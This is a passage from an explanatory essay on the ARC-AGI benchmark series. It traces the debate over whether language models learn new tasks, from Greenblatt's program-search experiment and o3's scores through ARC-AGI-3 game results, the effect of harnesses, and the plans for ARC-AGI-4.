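- Choosing among a few thousand programs is not itself learning.
- Language models never learn while people use them.

He rejected the last of these. A few thousand random Python programs would almost never include a correct one, so GPT-4o must have worked out a good deal from the examples before the selection began. He called this learning real but much weaker than a person's. He also thought poor vision and careless coding held the model back.

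Chollet thought the experiment supported his position. In comments quoted under Greenblatt's post, he called the combination "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to a system that works with explicit symbols, here a Python interpreter. He counted the method as program search. The language model guides the search and so makes it manageable, which is the role he had proposed for it. He had already told Patel that adding a code interpreter would be legitimate.

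Greenblatt replied that if any model with access to Python is neurosymbolic, the claim that neurosymbolic methods are necessary is not very interesting. Human software engineers need an interpreter too. Other readers gave the credit to Greenblatt, because he had studied the puzzles and designed the procedure. He answered that giving a worker examples and many attempts does not mean someone else did the thinking.

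Search can do quite well on ARC without a language model. Chollet and colleagues point out that the entries in a 2020 competition, nearly all of which worked this way, together solved 49% of the private puzzles. The best single system of this kind solved 40%. By that standard, 43% is only a small advance. But those searches used small sets of operations that people had designed for ARC, while GPT-4o wrote in an ordinary programming language, where a blind search would be hopeless.

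The result depended on both the model and the search. In Chollet's metaphor, GPT-4o supplied plausible plans for a road, the interpreter showed which of them reached the destination, and the whole system was the road-building company. This fits Chollet's claim that pre-training alone is not enough, but it weakens his claim that the missing part is the hard one. Patel had suggested that developers could add that part fairly easily, and one person got a crude version working in six days. That version was also inefficient, using more than 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier systems. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like this would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%.

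### What would change Chollet's mind

Patel asked what a future GPT-5 would have to do to convince Chollet that it was on the path to general intelligence. Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He would apply the same standard to any other kind of AI.

When Patel asked whether AI would be on track for general intelligence if a model scored 80% on ARC within a year, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes." But he wanted the model to reach that score without training that tried to anticipate the test.

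Chollet did not say how many cases would make a critical mass. It is also hard to establish that a task is new to a model trained on much of the web, as the disagreement over Gemini 1.5 showed. Hidden puzzles partly avoid this problem, because both sides can agree that they are new before anyone sees the score.

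## Whether newer models adapt to unfamiliar tasks

In December 2024, six months after Chollet told Patel that a score of 80% on ARC might change his mind, OpenAI's o3 exceeded that score. It scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. In his announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called the jump surprising and credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He later gave a more reserved assessment, that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows non-zero fluid intelligence.

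Chollet had also wanted the score to come without training that anticipated the test, and o3's record on this is mixed. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet did not object, since the organisers publish those puzzles for training, and OpenAI said they were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. This practice could teach o3 the format and some common patterns, but not the rules of the hidden puzzles. It still counts as priors, though, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without it.

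The larger run was also expensive, at about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 got comparable results for about $12 a puzzle, mostly because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

### Scale or search

In ARC Prize's report on the result, Chollet argued that nobody could have got o3's scores by giving GPT-4 more computing power. He guessed that o3 explores many possible chains of reasoning for each puzzle, with some kind of evaluator steering it towards the promising ones. He regards each chain as a program written in ordinary language, so on this account o3 was doing program search. Its two scores fit this idea, because o3 gained 12 points just by working longer on each puzzle.

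However, OpenAI had not published o3's design. It had described o3's predecessor, o1, as a large language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to good answers. Such a model can try an idea, notice a mistake and start again as it predicts one token after another, without a separate search program. Sceptics therefore reply that o3 is still a language model. In a forum thread, the commenter ACCount37 wrote that ARC tests "usually get solved with a bigger badder LLM".

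This reply doesn't refute Chollet's 2024 argument, which was about pre-training alone, because o3 had further training and much more time to think. It does weaken his account of what was missing, since o3's performance suggests that a language model can learn to do much of the program search itself.

### Harder puzzles, then games

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the coloured-grid format but made the puzzles harder for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The organisers therefore give a human score of 100%, although the average individual scored about 60%.

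The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%, after its makers had generated hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles. Commercial models matched human scores soon afterwards. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) attributes the rise to developers' work on the test itself, which is the danger Chollet had described to Patel.

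The competition results of 4 December 2026 went further. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85%. Their systems ran offline, so the entrants could not use the largest commercial models during the test.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player sees a grid and some controls but gets no instructions. It has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The player has to gather evidence during the game, whereas an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle provides all of it at the start.

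The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few moves a player needs compared with people new to the game. A player who finishes every level but makes many unnecessary moves will score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

*Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored less than 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning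 between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Results reported | Model | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 | Under 1% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
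| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the Opus 5 score, and Faisal gives the December scores. Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra under the Provider Adapter.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and attributes this partly to how Astra took notes. As it explored a game, Astra wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the situation.

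*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), reproduces one of ARC Prize's examples, from a game labelled s5i5. Part of Astra's note reads "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…", which records the level, the direction a central hub faces and the lengths of various mechanisms. Astra also wrote down which control performed which operation. With notes like these, a player can work out a move's effect before making it, and so waste fewer moves on trial and error.

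Better planning also made the test cheaper. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest. The highest setting cost less because Astra needed far fewer moves, even though it used more reasoning on each one.

Researchers had already built this kind of note-taking into a harness. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system that has a model write a Python simulation of each game, check it against everything seen so far, simplify it, and use it to plan. Astra's notes were less formal than a running program, but Astra seems to have arrived at the method without a controller prescribing those steps.

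This is the best evidence so far that a language model can build a new procedure during a task. Astra could not look up the rules of the hidden games, and it had to express them in a form it could plan with. In Chollet's metaphor, it surveyed unfamiliar ground and drew its own map before building.

### The weights or the harness

OpenAI's study of Sol shows that a harness can make a model seem much less capable than it is. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol's score on the 25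 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The finding casts doubt on some earlier diagnoses. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an ARC Prize analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1%. OpenAI looked at similar failures by Sol and concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness, which discarded its plans after each move. Losing plans this way could also produce systematic errors like those in the ARC Prize analysis.

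Schema's developers report that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with their more elaborate harness, according to an announcement quoted by the forum user westurner. The same weights scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 95.35%, depending on the software used with them.

Public games are weak evidence, though. A commenter on *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's paper, which describes the public set as "materially easier than the private set". Developers can also study the public games while they design a harness. Noqta, a technology company, cites an ARC Prize test of a harness tuned to particular public games, the equivalent of a finished road in Chollet's metaphor. With that harness, Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

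Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had not published, so its score is harder to explain in this way. But a fair comparison with Sol has to account for the harness. According to intenex, Sol's score on ARC Prize's chart was 7.8%, while a note gave an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the kind of harness that produced Astra's higher score.

| | Official or Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
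|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points under one harness and about 70 under the other. Preserving the reasoning adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. On these figures, changing the model made a larger difference than preserving the reasoning.

What the harness contributes also matters. Retained reasoning is the model's own earlier work, so a harness that preserves it supplies no ideas about the game. A harness that prompts the model to write and test a simulation supplies a method that the engineers thought of. Under Chollet's definition, that method would count among the priors of the combined system. It is a broad prior, useful in any game with stable rules, but it does some of the road-building company's work.

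Researchers have had trouble working out which parts of such a harness help. Rodionov (2026) concedes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that the earlier system combined so many features that nobody could tell which was responsible for its score. Tufa Labs, the eventual winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt an earlier entry, and that its gains came from better underlying models and the ability to take in images.

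### What counting moves leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by both priors and experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts moves, which are a rough measure of experience, and leaves out everything a model gained in training. Astra may have needed fewer moves than people because it learns more from each move or because its training had covered many similar games, and its score would be the same in either case.

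Chollet expected developers to prepare for ARC-AGI-3. In a February 2026 post quoted in the intenex thread, he predicted that the benchmark would last about a year and that scores would "go up fast" if large companies targeted it. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train one on thousands of invented games in the same style. The score does not account for such training, or for the priors that human testers bring, including years of playing video games.

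A ranking by learning efficiency might reward some much smaller systems. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for each. Both systems score far below the leaders, but they also start with far less general knowledge. Their makers did build them with ARC in mind, though, and that preparation would count against them.

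The score also doesn't measure whether a model keeps a skill after the game. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model builds on what it has just learned within a game, since the model can carry its notes from one level to the next. But Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article from a Chinese business and technology site, points out that Astra discards its notation after use and cannot accumulate it across tasks. In Chollet's metaphor, Astra builds a road but doesn't keep it for later trips. A person who masters one game usually starts the next with a few new tricks.

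Developers can add longer memory through the harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that stores memories and writes reusable skills while it plays, without changing the model's weights. A test of this ability would have to present tasks in sequence and check whether earlier ones made later ones easier.

### Did Astra begin an "AGI era"?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this as a claim about how people may one day look back on the moment, not as an announcement that Astra had passed a test for AGI. According to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the company's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual concept.

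Ganglani (2026) notes in *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* that ARC Prize praised the result but would not call Astra AGI. Under ARC Prize's definition, AGI must learn as efficiently as a human across every skill a human can acquire, and Astra did so only on a set of small games with fixed rules and quick feedback.

Chollet was nevertheless impressed. He had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, but Astra came close to a perfect score in about six months. In a statement quoted in the intenex thread, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that the new models would make people question views they had formed from earlier ones. Pixel Magazine reports that he also now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

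Marcus had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he called Astra's notes "extraordinarily" vindicating. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where it can check its answers and to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, though he called this view very tentative. Chollet could claim some vindication too, since he had long wanted systems to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. But in Greenblatt's experiment the symbolic part was a separate Python interpreter, while Astra wrote and used its own symbols in text.

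Astra's results on other tests are less dramatic. Pixel Magazine reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same score as Sol. Epoch AI, a research organisation with an index covering more than 50 tests, put Astra clearly in first place. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence would allow for an eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 with no change on a broad index of knowledge and coding. These results would also fit a model that had become much better at learning games and not much better at anything else.

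### ARC-AGI-4 and the goalposts

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

Commenters in the intenex thread complained that each time AI beats an ARC test, the organisers produce another and say AGI is still some way off. If no score could ever count as success, we could not use the tests to judge whether AGI had arrived.

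ARC Prize replies that the series exists to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so a new test has to start where the last one stopped being informative. It had announced ARC-AGI-2 before o3's result made the first test look easy to beat. In his report on o3, Chollet gave the series an end point, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That standard has stayed the same through three versions of the test, and AI could meet it.

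That defence will be harder to make for ARC-AGI-4 than for its predecessors. Most people can work out a small game, but few regularly produce ideas that nobody has had before. If the new tasks require such ideas, AI could fail them just as most people would, and the result would be of little use for measuring the gap between the two. The organisers could avoid this by testing for small inventions that ordinary people make without training, such as finding a new use for a familiar tool.
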